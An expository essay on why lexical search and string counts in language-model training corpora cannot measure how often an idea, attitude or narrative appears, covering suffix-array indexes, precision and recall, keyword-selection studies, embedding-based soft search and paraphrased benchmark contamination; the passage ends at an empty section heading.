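# Why Lexical Search Cannot Measure How Often an Idea, Attitude or Narrative Appears in a Corpus

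## What a string count measures and what a concept count would need

Lexical search retrieves text by the exact words, phrases or patterns it contains, using, for example, keyword lists or queries that join keywords with AND and OR. In a corpus, which is a fixed collection of documents, it can count how many times the phrase "rogue AI" occurs. People who ask for that count usually want to know how many documents tell of an AI that turns on its makers. Those documents only partly overlap with the ones that contain the phrase. A story in which a ship's computer locks the crew outside may never use it, and a review of a spice-trading board game named "rogue AI" uses it without describing a revolt.

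A string count is the number of times a given sequence of characters or words occurs, or the number of documents that contain it. A concept count is the number of documents or passages that express a given idea, attitude or narrative, whatever words they use.

Interest in counting both strings and concepts has grown with language models, which learn from corpora too large for anyone to read. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, examined ten such corpora and remarked that developers train models on them "without knowing what ideas, topics, toxicity, or personal information they contain". The toolkit that Elazar and colleagues built in response is based on counting and searching for strings.

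Language models are trained in stages. During pretraining, the long first stage, a model learns to predict general text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Post-training covers the later stages that shape the model into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence for one family of open models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, most of them from web pages. Next came 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, then a stage on long documents. Post-training used example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. The developers published the text of every stage. Few others do, and outsiders cannot count anything in training text that has not been released.

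### How an index counts a string

The obvious way to count phrases is to store a table of every n-gram (a sequence of n consecutive tokens) with its count. Such tables grow quickly as n increases. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a table of 5-grams alone would take up 28 terabytes for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. The paper's search engine, also called infini-gram, stores a suffix array instead.

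A suffix is the part of a string from some position to its end, so the string aabaca has six: aabaca, abaca, baca, aca, ca and a. Sorted alphabetically, they are a, aabaca, abaca, aca, baca and ca, and the suffix array lists their starting positions in that order. Every occurrence of a query is the beginning of some suffix, and sorting puts suffixes that begin alike next to each other. To count "a", the engine finds the first and last suffixes that begin with a and calculates how many places they span, which here is four. It finds each end by repeatedly halving the range left to search, so even 1.4 trillion tokens require only about forty comparisons per end. Liu and colleagues measured an average of under 20 milliseconds per count on a corpus of that size, and the length of the phrase made almost no difference up to a thousand tokens. They indexed four open corpora totalling 5 trillion tokens.

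The index takes up several times as much disk space as the text. Storing an index of the whole internet by earlier methods would cost around $500,000 a month, according to the Allen School (2026), the computer science school at the University of Washington where much of this work took place. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the FM-index, a compressed relative of the suffix array, which biologists use to search genetic sequences. The FM-index keeps only every 32nd entry of the suffix array and adds a compressed list of the character before each sorted suffix. To count a query, the search works backwards from the last character. For "ca" in "aabaca", it starts with the four suffixes that begin with "a". The characters before them are c, nothing, a and b. One of these is a c, so "ca" occurs once. This kind of index is 44 percent of the size of the text. The doctoral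 thesis *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (2025), which covers both engines, reports that 83 terabytes of text have been indexed so far, including the snapshots that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, took between January and July 2025.

These counts are exact, but only for the specific string searched. Xu and colleagues list as a limitation that their search is case-sensitive and misses text with small differences, so "rogue AI", "Rogue AI" and "rogue A.I." are three separate queries. The older engine, infini-gram, matches whole tokens, so a search for "a" does not count the letter inside other words, according to the documentation in *API Endpoint*. Counts for queries that join phrases are less exact. By default, the engine finds two phrases joined by AND only if no more than 100 tokens separate them. If a phrase has more than 50,000 matches, the engine estimates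 the joint count from a random subset, and the estimate can be zero even for a pair as ordinary as "birds AND oil".

A count of a single string, though, can be exact. "University of Washington" occurs 2,349,754 times in RedPajama, an open corpus of 931 million documents.

### Occurrences, documents and copies

It is less clear that anyone needs this number, because it counts occurrences rather than books, and the two counts can differ greatly. In the Google Books data for 2000, which *Anatomy of Scientific Evolution* (2014) reproduces, the word "work" occurred 7,285,922 times in 100,673 books, or about 72 times per book. The number of occurrences is the right count for measuring how much of the text consists of that word. For a concept, the number of books is usually closer to what is needed, since a novel that repeats "rogue AI" forty times is still one novel.

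Search tools do not always let users choose between counting matches and counting articles. The University of Graz's *A queryable corpus of (almost) all the news in the world* presents Infini-News, an index of 1.36 billion news articles that draws a year-by-year curve for any phrase a visitor types. According to a note on the page, the curve counts matches, so a term used twice in one article counts twice. If journalists began to repeat a phrase more often within each article, the curve would rise even if the number of articles on the subject stayed the same. Users can also get the number of articles, but according to the documentation they have to go through every page of matches and merge those from the same article.

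Documents are also an uneven unit because they vary so much in length. Liu and colleagues give an average length of 857 tokens for the documents they indexed, and mention single documents as long as 20 million. Elazar and colleagues found that the longest document in both RedPajama and The Pile, another open corpus, is an encyclopedia of the social and behavioral sciences with 28 million tokens. A document count includes it as one document, the same as a recipe. In the pretraining mix for Olmo 3, academic PDFs make up about 2 percent of the documents but 13.6 percent of the tokens. If an idea about AI were common in academic papers and rare elsewhere, it would be marginal by share of documents and fairly prominent by share of tokens.

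Copies also affect a string count. Elazar and colleagues found that about half the documents in RedPajama are duplicates. Ettinger and colleagues had 38.7 billion web documents after filtering out spam and similar material, and 9.7 billion after they also removed exact copies, near-copies and repeated passages. That step could cut a phrase's document count by three quarters, even though what people wrote hadn't changed.

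Whether copies should count depends on what the count is for. A historian of opinion may want to count each text once, because one person wrote it once. Someone studying what readers came across would rather include the reposts, since each reached its own readers. Neither the raw nor the deduplicated collection is quite right for studying what a model learned. After removing copies, Ettinger and colleagues deliberately repeated some text that their quality classifier rated highly. In their example, the training mix leaves out the bottom 40 percent of documents and repeats the top 5 percent seven times.

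Copies also differ in kind. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a manual inspection of repeated chunks of text. The most frequent chunks were mostly page templates, navigation menus, copyright statements and advertisements. The less frequent ones included ordinary paragraphs, quotations, reposts and text carried over between versions of a document. A high string count may therefore come largely from a footer on one large website, while a moderately high count may reflect a passage that people thought worth repeating, which is evidence about how widely an idea has spread.

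### When two passages count as the same

Exact search can match strings without anyone judging whether they are the same, but before counting a concept, someone must decide when two passages express the same concept and how much text makes up one instance. Coders, as social scientists call the people who read and label text, make these decisions, and the answers depend on the kind of concept.

An idea is a claim that a text puts before the reader, for instance that a sufficiently capable AI will turn on its makers. Two passages express the same idea if, read in context, anyone who accepted the one would have to accept the other. How strict this test is depends on how finely the coders distinguish ideas. "Our inventions always destroy us" makes a broader claim than one about AI, and the coders need to decide in advance whether it falls under the idea. They code passages, often a sentence or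 two long, and count a document if it contains at least one that expresses the idea. A text can put a claim before the reader without asserting it, so an article that debunks the idea expresses it as plainly as one that warns of it. Whether to count the debunking depends on what the count is supposed to explain.

An attitude is a stance for or against some target, held by an identifiable speaker, and two passages show the same attitude when target and direction agree. A news report that quotes two senators against a ban on autonomous weapons and one in favour contains three attitudes, one for each senator, and its author may have none. The sensible unit to count is therefore the pair of speaker and target. A count of "documents hostile to the ban" would have to classify the whole report as hostile or not, and either classification would be wrong.

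A norm is a rule about what some group of agents must, may or must not do in certain circumstances. Two passages carry the same norm only if the agents, the conduct, the circumstances and the force of the rule all match. Advice to be honest, for example, is weaker than a duty to be honest. A text may state the rule or show it only through how people respond to a breach. If a crew shuts down a machine for lying and nobody in the story finds this strange, the story implies that machines must be honest. The whole episode should then be counted as one instance, though it may run over several pages and never include the word "honest".

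A narrative is larger still. It is a pattern of events linked in time and cause, with roles that different characters can fill. Two texts tell the same narrative when a reader can match their characters by role and the matched events follow the same causal order. *Frankenstein* and a thriller about a trading program that ruins the bank that built it both have a maker, a creation and a revolt, but they share little vocabulary. Coders again have to decide how much must match, such as whether the creation needs a grievance. The unit is a whole work, or a series of news reports that together tell one story, because a single paragraph may contain only the middle.

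Finally, a persona is a character that a text portrays or that a model speaks as. Two portrayals show the same persona if the characters are disposed to act in the same ways, even if their names differ. A history of cinema can mention HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, without portraying the character. A short story can portray the same persona without using the name if it gives an unnamed computer HAL's courtesy and priorities. One character in one work counts as one instance, however many pages it appears on.

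Two careful coders could settle some of these points differently and get different concept counts. The number of documents in which an AI turns on its makers is defined only once there is a written rule for what counts as an AI, as turning and as a maker. String counts do not have this problem, but that is no reason to think that a string count approximates the concept count under any particular rule.

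### From hits to a concept count

Suppose the coders have written rules that determine whether each document in the corpus expresses the concept. Let K be the number of documents that do. A search returns H matching documents, or hits. Precision, P, is the share of the hits that express the concept. Recall, R, is the share of those K documents that the search returns. *Validation of Database Search Terms for Content Analysis* (2006) proposed precision and recall as the criteria for judging a search phrase, using news reports about cancer as its example.

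Now consider the documents that match the search and also express the concept. Starting from the hits, there are H × P of them. Starting from the concept, there are K × R. These are the same documents, so H × P = K × R, and as long as recall is not zero,

K = H × P / R.

Dividing K by the number of documents in the corpus gives the prevalence of the concept.

Suppose a search for "rogue AI" and a few similar phrases returns 2 million documents, and readers find that half of them, or 1 million, describe an AI turning on its makers. If the search caught 80 percent of all such documents, the corpus holds 1.25 million of them. If it caught 20 percent, the corpus holds 5 million, and if it caught 10 percent, 10 million. The same search result and precision are therefore compatible with totals that differ by a factor of eight.

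The formula also shows that the raw count K equals the true count H whenever precision equals recall, however low both are. If both are 0.3, seven in ten hits are wrong and the search misses seven in ten of the relevant documents, but the total is still exactly right. A plausible total is therefore weak evidence that a search works.

Precision is far easier to estimate than recall, because it depends only on the hits, and someone can read a few hundred of those. Recall also depends on the relevant documents the search missed, which could be anywhere among those it did not return. DCLM-baseline, one of the corpora that infini-gram serves, has about 2.95 billion documents. If one in a thousand of the unmatched documents expressed the concept, the search would have missed about 2.9 million of them, and recall in the example above would be about 0.25. Someone who read five hundred unmatched documents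 at random would probably find none that expressed the concept.

Recall cannot exceed 1, so precision alone is enough to set a lower bound on K, which is H × P. Anyone who has checked the hits can therefore say "at least 1 million documents". A lower bound can show that a corpus contains a large amount of a certain kind of text, but it cannot show that a kind of text is rare.

Checks of either sort are uncommon. *Noise Pollution*, a study of search terms in journalism research, reviews 105 published studies that gathered their texts by search term and then analysed them automatically. Only 12.4 percent mentioned any measure of how well the terms worked.

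#### Comparing two corpora or two years

A common defence of string counts grants that the level is wrong and holds that the comparison is still good. If the same search returns twice as many documents this year as last, surely the subject has grown, whatever the true totals are. Write the identity once for each year, with subscripts 1 and 2, and divide:

K₂ / K₁ = (H₂ / H₁) × (P₂ / R₂) / (P₁ / R₁).

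The hits give the right ratio only if P/R is the same in both years, so precision and recall can change only in the same proportion. Otherwise, the comparison can get both the direction and the size of the change wrong. Suppose a phrase appears in 1 million documents in the first year and 2 million in the second, in corpora of equal size. Precision stays at 0.5, but recall rises from 0.2 to 0.5 because writers who used to describe the thing in their own words have adopted the fashionable term. The concept count then falls by a fifth, from 2.5 million to 2 million, although hits have doubled. Converting hits to a rate per million articles does not help, because it corrects for corpus size but not for the change in P/R.

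*Noise Pollution* offers a fairly gentle test of how far the ratio moves in real data. It compares two searches of English-language news from 2016 to 2020, both aimed at articles with climate change as their main topic. The broad search, for variants of "climate change" and "global warming", returned 97,828 articles with a precision of 0.56. A more careful combination of terms returned 45,532, with a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.83. The raw counts differ by a factor of more than two, but applying the identity brings them much closer. It gives about 55,000 relevant articles for the broad search, whose recall is 1 because the archive consisted of its results, and about 47,000 for the careful one. Some of the remaining gap may be sampling error, because the precision and recall figures rest on 500 hand-labelled articles. Those articles all came from the broad search, so the recall of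 0.83 does not account for articles that search missed, such as one about a flooded coast or a coal phase-out that used neither phrase.

The study partly supports using string counts to track trends. Over the five years, the broad and careful searches produced very similar curves of attention, but the broad search placed the worldwide peak of coverage in January 2017 and the careful one placed it in June. Either search would have shown the general trend, but a researcher using the broad one to find which event drew the most coverage would have looked in the wrong month. Climate change is also a favourable case for string counts, since it has a standard name that nearly everyone uses.

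The drift can be much larger across corpora, even for content that is almost pure pattern. Elazar and colleagues searched ten corpora for email addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses, using one fixed pattern for each, and checked 100 random matches per corpus by hand. Precision for email addresses was 99 percent in OpenWebText, a corpus of web pages, and 43 percent in The Pile. For telephone numbers, it was 100 percent in S2ORC and 31 percent in peS2o, both collections of academic papers, and 7 percent in LAION-2B-en, which consists of image captions. The patterns and the definition of a correct match were the same in every corpus, and only the kind of text changed. They report precision for every count but not recall, so the true totals remain unknown.

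### The argument and where it could fail

All this gives the case against reading a string count as a concept count a definite form. It has three premises.

People can express a concept in an open-ended number of ways, so no list of strings covers them all, and recall falls below 1 by an amount that can't be determined from the list. The strings on the list also have other uses, so precision is below 1 too. As a small example, "work" appears in the Google Books data about 5.4 million times as a noun and 1.8 million times as a verb. Both error rates vary with who is writing, the genre, and the writer's attitude to the subject, so there is no reason to expect P/R to stay constant from one corpus or year to the next. If all three points hold, a string count cannot establish how common a concept is, or whether it is becoming more common, without outside evidence such as readers' judgments of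 a sample of documents.

Random errors in single documents cancel out over trillions of tokens, but a larger corpus does not remove the error from P/R. This ratio is a property of the search and the corpus together, and it multiplies the result by the same factor at any scale. A longer list of terms doesn't solve the problem either, because precision and recall often trade off, as *Noise Pollution* points out. Terms that catch more of the right documents tend to bring in more of the wrong ones. Searches that also match similar words change both error rates but don't show what either rate is.

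String counts are still useful when a researcher is looking for particular wording. Xu and colleagues used their engine to check whether questions from standard tests of language models had leaked into web text. They counted a question as leaked if at least 80 percent of its 50-character stretches appeared in the corpus, then had a language model sort the matches. Between 1 and about 3 percent were false, mostly for very short questions such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which appeared in an unrelated piece of dialogue. Precision of about 97 percent or better is to be expected when the target is itself a string. Even then, high precision does not imply high recall, because the search misses leaked questions that someone has reworded, and these might still help a model on the test.

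The premises are claims about how people write, and they can hold for one concept and fail for another. A slogan has more or less one wording. A technical term may keep the same precision and recall for decades within one profession, so its string count tracks its use quite well. To defend a string count of AIs that turn on their makers, someone would have to show that P/R for the chosen phrases is about the same in film reviews, safety papers, fan fiction and political speeches, or that the mix of these genres did not change.

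## When the idea is put in other words

The case against string counts depends most on the premise that people can express a concept in an open-ended number of ways. Historians of ideas faced this problem long before anyone could search trillions of words, because the people they study often had no word for the idea in question.

### Having a concept without the word

In *Язык и политические изменения*, the Russian translation of a 1989 essay, the historian of political thought Quentin Skinner (2005) disagrees with Raymond Williams, whose book *Keywords* traced how words such as "nature" and "democracy" changed their meaning. Skinner argues that understanding how a person sees the world requires knowing which concepts the person has, and that a list of the person's words is not enough to establish that. His example is John Milton, who opens *Paradise Lost* by promising things that nobody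 has yet attempted in prose or verse. Being original clearly mattered to Milton as a poet, but the word "originality" entered the language about a century after he died. A history of that word would not be a history of the concept.

Skinner also points out that a whole community may confidently use a term such as "being" or "infinity" although no concept corresponds to the way they use it. He still thinks the surest sign that a group has consciously acquired a new concept is that it develops a vocabulary for discussing it. He says this is normally so, by which he means that having the vocabulary is neither necessary nor sufficient for having the concept.

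Google's Ngram Viewer plots how often a word occurs each year in millions of scanned books, and many people now read a rising curve as the rise of an idea. The curve for "originality" should be at zero in 1667, when *Paradise Lost* appeared. Hits and recall in the identity K = H × P / R would then both be zero, so the formula would give no estimate. If Skinner is right about vocabularies, the later rise roughly dates when people began to discuss originality under that name, but it can't show how many writers valued originality before then, or whether more of them did afterwards.

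Some historians who work with computers therefore avoid single-word frequencies. *On Concepts as Historical Forms* measures which words go together in a large collection of eighteenth-century books and tries to distinguish changes in a word's meaning from changes in the concept. *The Idea of Liberty 1600-1800* applies its own statistical methods to the concept of liberty. Fitzmaurice (2022), in *From Constellations to Discursive Concepts*, also holds that a concept in discourse does not coincide with a word. Her method looks for groups of words that repeatedly occur together, and an analyst then reads them in context to decide what concept, if any, they express. This kind of work uses the computer to find candidates, but a reader still has to judge whether two passages share a concept.

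### A search that satisfied its users

Milton wrote three and a half centuries ago, so he may be an unfair test of a search for "originality" today. A fairer test would use recent documents and searchers who know the subject well. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) reports such a test on just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, which lawyers were using to defend a company in a large lawsuit. The search system, IBM's STAIRS, could find any word or combination of words, and could require the words to be adjacent or in the same sentence or paragraph.

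The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew both the case and the system turned these into queries. The lawyers rated each retrieved document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask for a new search as often as they liked. They had said at the start that they needed at least 75 percent of the relevant documents. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied.

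Blair and Maron then measured precision and recall for 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their sampling. Precision averaged 79 percent. Recall was harder to measure because, for most requests, fewer than 2 percent of the documents were relevant, so a random sample of all the unretrieved documents would have had to be very large. Blair and Maron instead drew random samples from parts of the unretrieved collection that they expected to be rich in relevant documents. The lawyers rated the samples without knowing that these were not ordinary search results, and their ratings gave an estimate of how many relevant documents the searches had missed in those parts.

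Average recall was 20 percent. This is an upper bound, because the estimate leaves out any relevant documents in the parts of the collection that nobody sampled, which would add to the total but not to the number found. Only one of the 40 requests reached the 75 percent that the lawyers had asked for. The lowest recall was 2.8 percent, on a request for which every hit was relevant. Such a search could easily satisfy a lawyer, who would see the relevant documents it found but not the ones it missed.

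The variation between requests is a bigger problem for counting than the low average recall, because no single multiplier can correct every count. At the average precision and recall, there are almost four relevant documents for every hit. But this ratio, precision divided by recall, is about 36 for the request with 2.8 percent recall and about 1.3 for the most successful request. For a request with 50 percent recall and 19.6 percent precision it is 0.4, so the hits overstate the number of relevant documents. These differences arose within one collection, with one search system and the same four people.

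Better searchers would probably not have found much more. When a lawyer repeated five of the searches at the terminal, mean recall was 15.2 percent, compared with 10.7 percent for the paralegals on the same requests. The difference was not statistically significant.

Much of what the searches missed was the same matter in other words. For one request, the paralegals had found three useful terms, and Blair and Maron later found 26 more that brought in further relevant documents. For another, they added 44 to the original four. Relevant documents about "steel quantity" sometimes gave only the number of girders, beams and frames. Other documents misspelled "gauge" as "guage", or called a burnt-out circuit "fried". But some of the missed documents were not paraphrases. A document was relevant if the lawyer judged it useful, and this included papers about the situation before an accident, which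 could hardly mention the accident. A concept count with a narrower rule for relevance might have had a higher recall.

The longest trail began with "trap correction". Some documents used the term "wire warp" for the same thing, and others used "shunt correction system". Its inventor, a man named Coxwell, called it the "Roman circle method" in his own papers. Those papers led to tests in another city, where everyone called it the "air truck". Blair and Maron spent more than a 40-hour week following this trail and stopped because they had run out of time, though they saw no reason to think they had reached the end.

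#### The cost of joining terms

Adding all these terms to a query would also bring in irrelevant documents, and on this collection many single terms returned more than 10,000 documents each. The usual remedy is to require a second term as well, and Blair and Maron worked out what that costs. Suppose a searcher thinks of one useful word with probability 0.6 and of another with probability 0.5, while a relevant document contains them with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6. If all these events are independent, the chance that the searcher asks for both words and the document contains both is

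0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.126.

If a query joins five words with AND and each of the ten probabilities is 0.7, the chance of retrieving a relevant document is 0.7 to the tenth power, or 0.028. If each probability is 0.5, which Blair and Maron thought more realistic, the query retrieves about one in a thousand relevant documents.

This estimate is somewhat too pessimistic for a query that is already written. Half the factors are the chances that the searcher thinks of the words, and these drop out once the words are in the query. Recall for five words is then about 17 percent at a probability of 0.7 per word, and 3 percent at 0.5. Words on the same subject also tend to occur together, which would raise both figures. Even so, adding another word with AND can never raise recall and usually lowers it.

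Unlike the lawyers, people who count strings in training text don't have to read the hits, so they can join their terms with OR and accept 10,000 or 10 million results. This improves recall and lowers precision, but it only finds text containing terms they have thought of.

### Word choice follows opinion

The documents a search misses often differ from the ones it finds, so low recall can distort a researcher's description of the contents as well as the total. One of the lawyers' requests was for everything that discussed a certain accident, and the queries combined the word "accident" with some relevant names. Blair and Maron found that people who wrote critically about the event called it an "accident", while those who had been involved in it, and were perhaps to blame, preferred "an unfortunate situation" or "a difficulty". The search therefore favoured the critics' account.

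In an invented example, 200 documents discuss the accident, half of them by critics and half by people who were involved. A search for "accident" finds 60 of the critics' documents and 10 of the others. Among the 70 hits, 86 percent are critical, although the true share is 50 percent. Using the identity from the previous section to correct for the recall of 0.35 gives the right total of 200 documents but leaves the critical share at 86 percent. To correct the share, the researcher would need to know the recall for each attitude separately.

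The same could easily happen with text about AI. A critic may write that a "rogue AI" deleted a customer's files, while the company that built it may report "unexpected behaviour". Someone who searched for "rogue AI" and measured how the results portray AI would mostly be measuring how critics portray it.

In *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, King, Lam and Roberts (2017) asked 43 people, most of them political science students at a selective college, to list keywords that would separate Twitter posts about Obamacare from the rest of a set of 10,000. All the posts contained the word "healthcare" and dated from around the US Supreme Court's decision on Obamacare. Participants could look at a sample of the posts first. The median participant listed eight words, and no two people produced the same list. Together they came up with 149 different words,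 66 percent of which appeared on only one person's list.

The participants knew far more of the words than they listed. Nearly all of the 149 words are recognisably connected with Obamacare, and any of the students would probably have accepted most of them if asked. King and colleagues attribute the gap to a well-studied feature of memory. Seeing one word of a set helps people remember others, but seeing more than a few makes the rest harder to recall. So a researcher who has just written down eight good keywords may struggle to think of a ninth.

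They repeated the exercise with posts about the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, and this time also measured how the choice of list affected a result. Using a fixed dictionary, they scored each word in a post as −1, 0 or +1 according to its sentiment, added up the scores, and averaged the totals over all the posts that a participant's list retrieved. Although all 43 participants had received the same instructions, some lists made the public mood in the month after the bombing look extremely negative, others only slightly negative, and a few positive. The results seem to have differed because people turn from the horror of such an event to solidarity, and change their words as they do. People in Boston moved from the tag #BostonBombings to #BostonStrong, so anyone who kept searching for the old tag missed their later posts.

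Part of this spread may be an artefact. If the sentiment dictionary gives "love" a positive score, posts retrieved by the keyword "love" will score higher for that word alone. But the spread is not only an artefact, because political groups choose their words on purpose. Supporters of what people used to call "gay marriage" now often say "marriage equality", as King and colleagues note, and opponents of late-term abortion call it "partial-birth abortion". A list without one side's phrase therefore misses much of that side's opinion.

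### Whether the right query exists

Blair and Maron argued that trying to find the right query may be hopeless, even if one exists. They considered the objection that the lawyers and the students chose the wrong words, and accepted that in principle some combination of terms will pick out virtually any set of documents. But they compared the searcher's position to that of a customer for whom a company makes a combination lock. When the customer asks for the combination, the company says that finding it is the customer's problem.

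For a fixed corpus, a query that finds every relevant document and no others can be made by joining the complete text of every relevant document with OR, unless an irrelevant document contains the whole of a relevant one. So the claim that expressions are open-ended has to mean that nobody can write the right list of strings without first finding out which documents are relevant, and that a list fitted to one corpus may fail on the next, where other authors have used other words. This is weaker than claiming that no list would work for a given corpus, but it is enough for the argument, because someone who already knows which documents are relevant can count them without a query.

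A search that has found a fifth of the relevant documents looks much like one that has found them all. Blair and Maron eventually found many of the terms their searches had missed, but they had over 40 years of experience in information systems between them and sometimes spent more than 40 hours on one request. Even then, they thought they might not have found half of the missing documents.

King and colleagues offer a practical way to find more of the combination, which relies on people recognising words better than they recall them. The user begins with a reference set of documents known to express the concept and a larger set to search. The program trains classifiers to tell the two sets apart. If a classifier mistakes a document from the larger set for a reference document, that document is probably on the same subject. The program ranks the words that are more common in such documents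 than in the rest of the larger set, and the user picks the useful ones. This should produce much better lists than unaided memory does. But a classifier is unlikely to make this mistake with a document that shares little vocabulary with the reference set, so someone who started with "trap correction" might well still miss the "air truck" papers.

Making the list of terms longer does little by itself to solve this problem. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over FineWeb with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, indexed 1.5 terabytes of training text in Italian, German, Swiss German and French, and built a system that can search all of it for hundreds or thousands of terms. The system can allow for typing errors, so it can match misspellings such as "guage". They describe this as "ensuring exhaustive coverage across millions of documents". The coverage is exhaustive in the sense that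 the search compares every document with every term, but it does not extend to wordings that are missing from the list.

### Searching for similar words

Perhaps a computer can look for the expressions that nobody can list in full. *SoftMatcha* (Deguchi, Kamoda and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that compares words by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from the contexts in which each word usually occurs. Cosine similarity measures how close two embeddings are in direction, with 1 meaning the same direction. For each word in the query, the program finds every word in its vocabulary that is similar enough by this measure and looks up where those words occur. It then keeps the places where matches for all the query words appear one after another in the query's order. A search for "Theorem 1" therefore also finds "Lemma 5".

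*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of search work on a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. The main obstacle is the number of combinations. If each word in a ten-word phrase had 20 acceptable substitutes, there would be about ten trillion variants to look up. Almost none of them occur in any text, so the program builds variants one word at a time from the left and discards any beginning that does not occur in the corpus. Given "olympics gold medal", it lists the words similar to "olympics" and keeps those that occur. It extends each of these with words that keep the result similar to "olympics gold", discards the pairs that do not occur, and adds a third word to the rest in the same way. Each check is an exact lookup in a sorted index, arranged so that it needs only one read from disk. The median search took about 90 milliseconds, and 95 percent of searches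 finished within 280 milliseconds.

To score a phrase, the program combines the similarities of its words. Let cᵢ be the cosine similarity between the i-th word of the query and the word in the same place in the text. With β set to 10,000, the score is

1 − log_β(1 + Σ(β^(1 − cᵢ) − 1)).

Yoneda and colleagues give the example of "gold medal" and "bronze medals". The similarity is 0.63 between "gold" and "bronze" and 0.85 between "medal" and "medals". The two terms in the sum are about 29.2 and 3.0, and adding 1 gives 33.2. The logarithm of 33.2 to the base 10,000 is 0.38, and subtracting this from 1 gives a score of 0.62. The formula works much like taking the lowest similarity, so the worst-matching word largely determines the score.

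In their search experiments, the program returned phrases that scored at least 0.45. By that standard, a bronze medal matches a gold one. A higher threshold would exclude this pair but would not solve the problem. When Yoneda and colleagues searched for "olympics gold medalist", the phrase "olympics silver medalist" scored 0.848, while "olympic gold medallist", which means the same as the query, scored 0.820. Any threshold that includes the alternative spelling therefore also includes the wrong medal. This happens because embeddings reflect the contexts in which words appear, and gold, silver and bronze appear in much the same contexts, as do many opposites. In an example from Deguchi and colleagues, "John was born in" also matches "Edward had died in". These results are sensible for someone browsing a corpus, but a method that can treat opposites as near-equivalents is a poor foundation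 for counting an attitude.

Word-by-word substitution still recovers a lot. The exact phrase "olympics gold medalist" occurs 838 times in the corpus, "olympic gold medalist" 95,816 times, and "olympic gold medallist" 22,506 times. The first phrase, which was the query, is slightly odd English, but people do write such queries, and an exact search for it would have missed more than 99 percent of these occurrences. The program also handles synonyms such as "significance" for "importance", and it allows for a missing or extra word, with only a small penalty for a word like "the".

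The program does not find an idea that someone has expressed in a different form. Yoneda and colleagues mention that it fails to match "U.S." with "United States", because one word has become two. A reader would see roughly the same warning in "we will lose control of AI" and "nobody will be able to switch these machines off", but a word-by-word comparison would find no counterparts for "lose" and "control" in the second sentence. Since the worst match dominates the score, a couple of missing counterparts are enough to make the score very low. Plots are harder still to find. The program takes queries of at most 12 tokens, and a story in which a machine turns on its makers may have no 12 tokens in which this happens. One novelist might describe the revolt in a chapter about an airlock and another over the course of a trial, and no phrase in one need resemble any phrase in the other.

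### Reworded test questions

It is usually easier to tell whether two exam questions ask for the same thing than whether two stories tell the same plot, which is partly a matter of judgment. Developers try to keep the questions in benchmarks, the standard tests of language models, out of their training text, usually by removing those they find with a form of lexical search. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, looked for any run of eight tokens that a training document shared with a test question, then extended the match token by token to measure the overlap. The report says, "A benchmark item that was paraphrased or translated will not be found."

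*MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a corpus of training text translated into 36 languages, warns that translated test questions can escape overlap checks and still inflate scores. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites experiments by Yang and colleagues in which test questions paraphrased in English also escaped n-gram detection and raised scores. It concludes that overlap search cannot be a complete solution even when the training text is public.

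Yoneda and colleagues tried their program on 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks. Exact matching flagged 338 of them as present in the corpus, and the softer search added 36. The researchers read all 36 and confirmed 29. In 18 of these, the wording differed by something like an added comma. In the other 11, the numbers were different, so that a problem about two numbers with a sum of 25 appeared with a sum of 139. Exact matching missed few questions by this count, but the count leaves out any that were rephrased more freely, because the softer search compares text word by word.

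Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for semantic duplicates of test questions in the training data of Olmo 3. A passage counted as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve the problem in it would be enough to solve the test question. They computed embeddings for whole passages in all the post-training data and 1 percent of the pretraining mix, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each test question, a language model judged up to 100 passages from among the closest in each of five datasets. One test question, for example, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its reference solution uses a stack. Its duplicate does the same task with a function that calls itself on each inner list, and shares hardly a line with the reference solution.

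By this standard, the data contained a duplicate of every question in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks, and of 76 percent of the questions in CodeForces, a set of harder competition problems. Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because the judge missed some of the looser duplicates and they checked only the closest passages. But the judge also accepted up to 5.5 percent of the non-duplicate pairs in a sample they labelled by hand. At that rate, 100 passages with no real duplicate could still produce about five false matches, enough to make almost any question look contaminated. A stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, which should have removed many of these mistakes, but the 100 percent figure for MBPP still needs some caution.

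Standard filters missed most of the confirmed pairs, a result that is harder to explain away. Spiesberger and colleagues rebuilt the published methods of several developers and ran them on the pairs. The best single method, a search for shared stretches of 50 characters that OpenAI used for GPT-4, removed 6.5 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3 percent of the MBPP pairs. All the methods together removed 10.9 and 0.6 percent. Even if half the pairs were false, the best method would have caught only about 13 percent of the true ones for CodeForces. The test is a little unfair to the filters, because the Olmo developers had already run their own, which may have removed the plainest copies. The definition of a duplicate is also broad, since it includes passages that pose a more general problem than the test question. Counting only strict paraphrases would give fewer duplicates, and the filters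 might catch a larger share of them.

Text that these filters miss can still change a model. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 items in 10,000 are semantic duplicates, and trained three models on data containing artificial duplicates of reasoning problems at that rate. The models' scores rose by 10 to 11 percentage points on other problems from the same benchmark, whose duplicates were not in the training data.

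## When the idea is implied and no words state it

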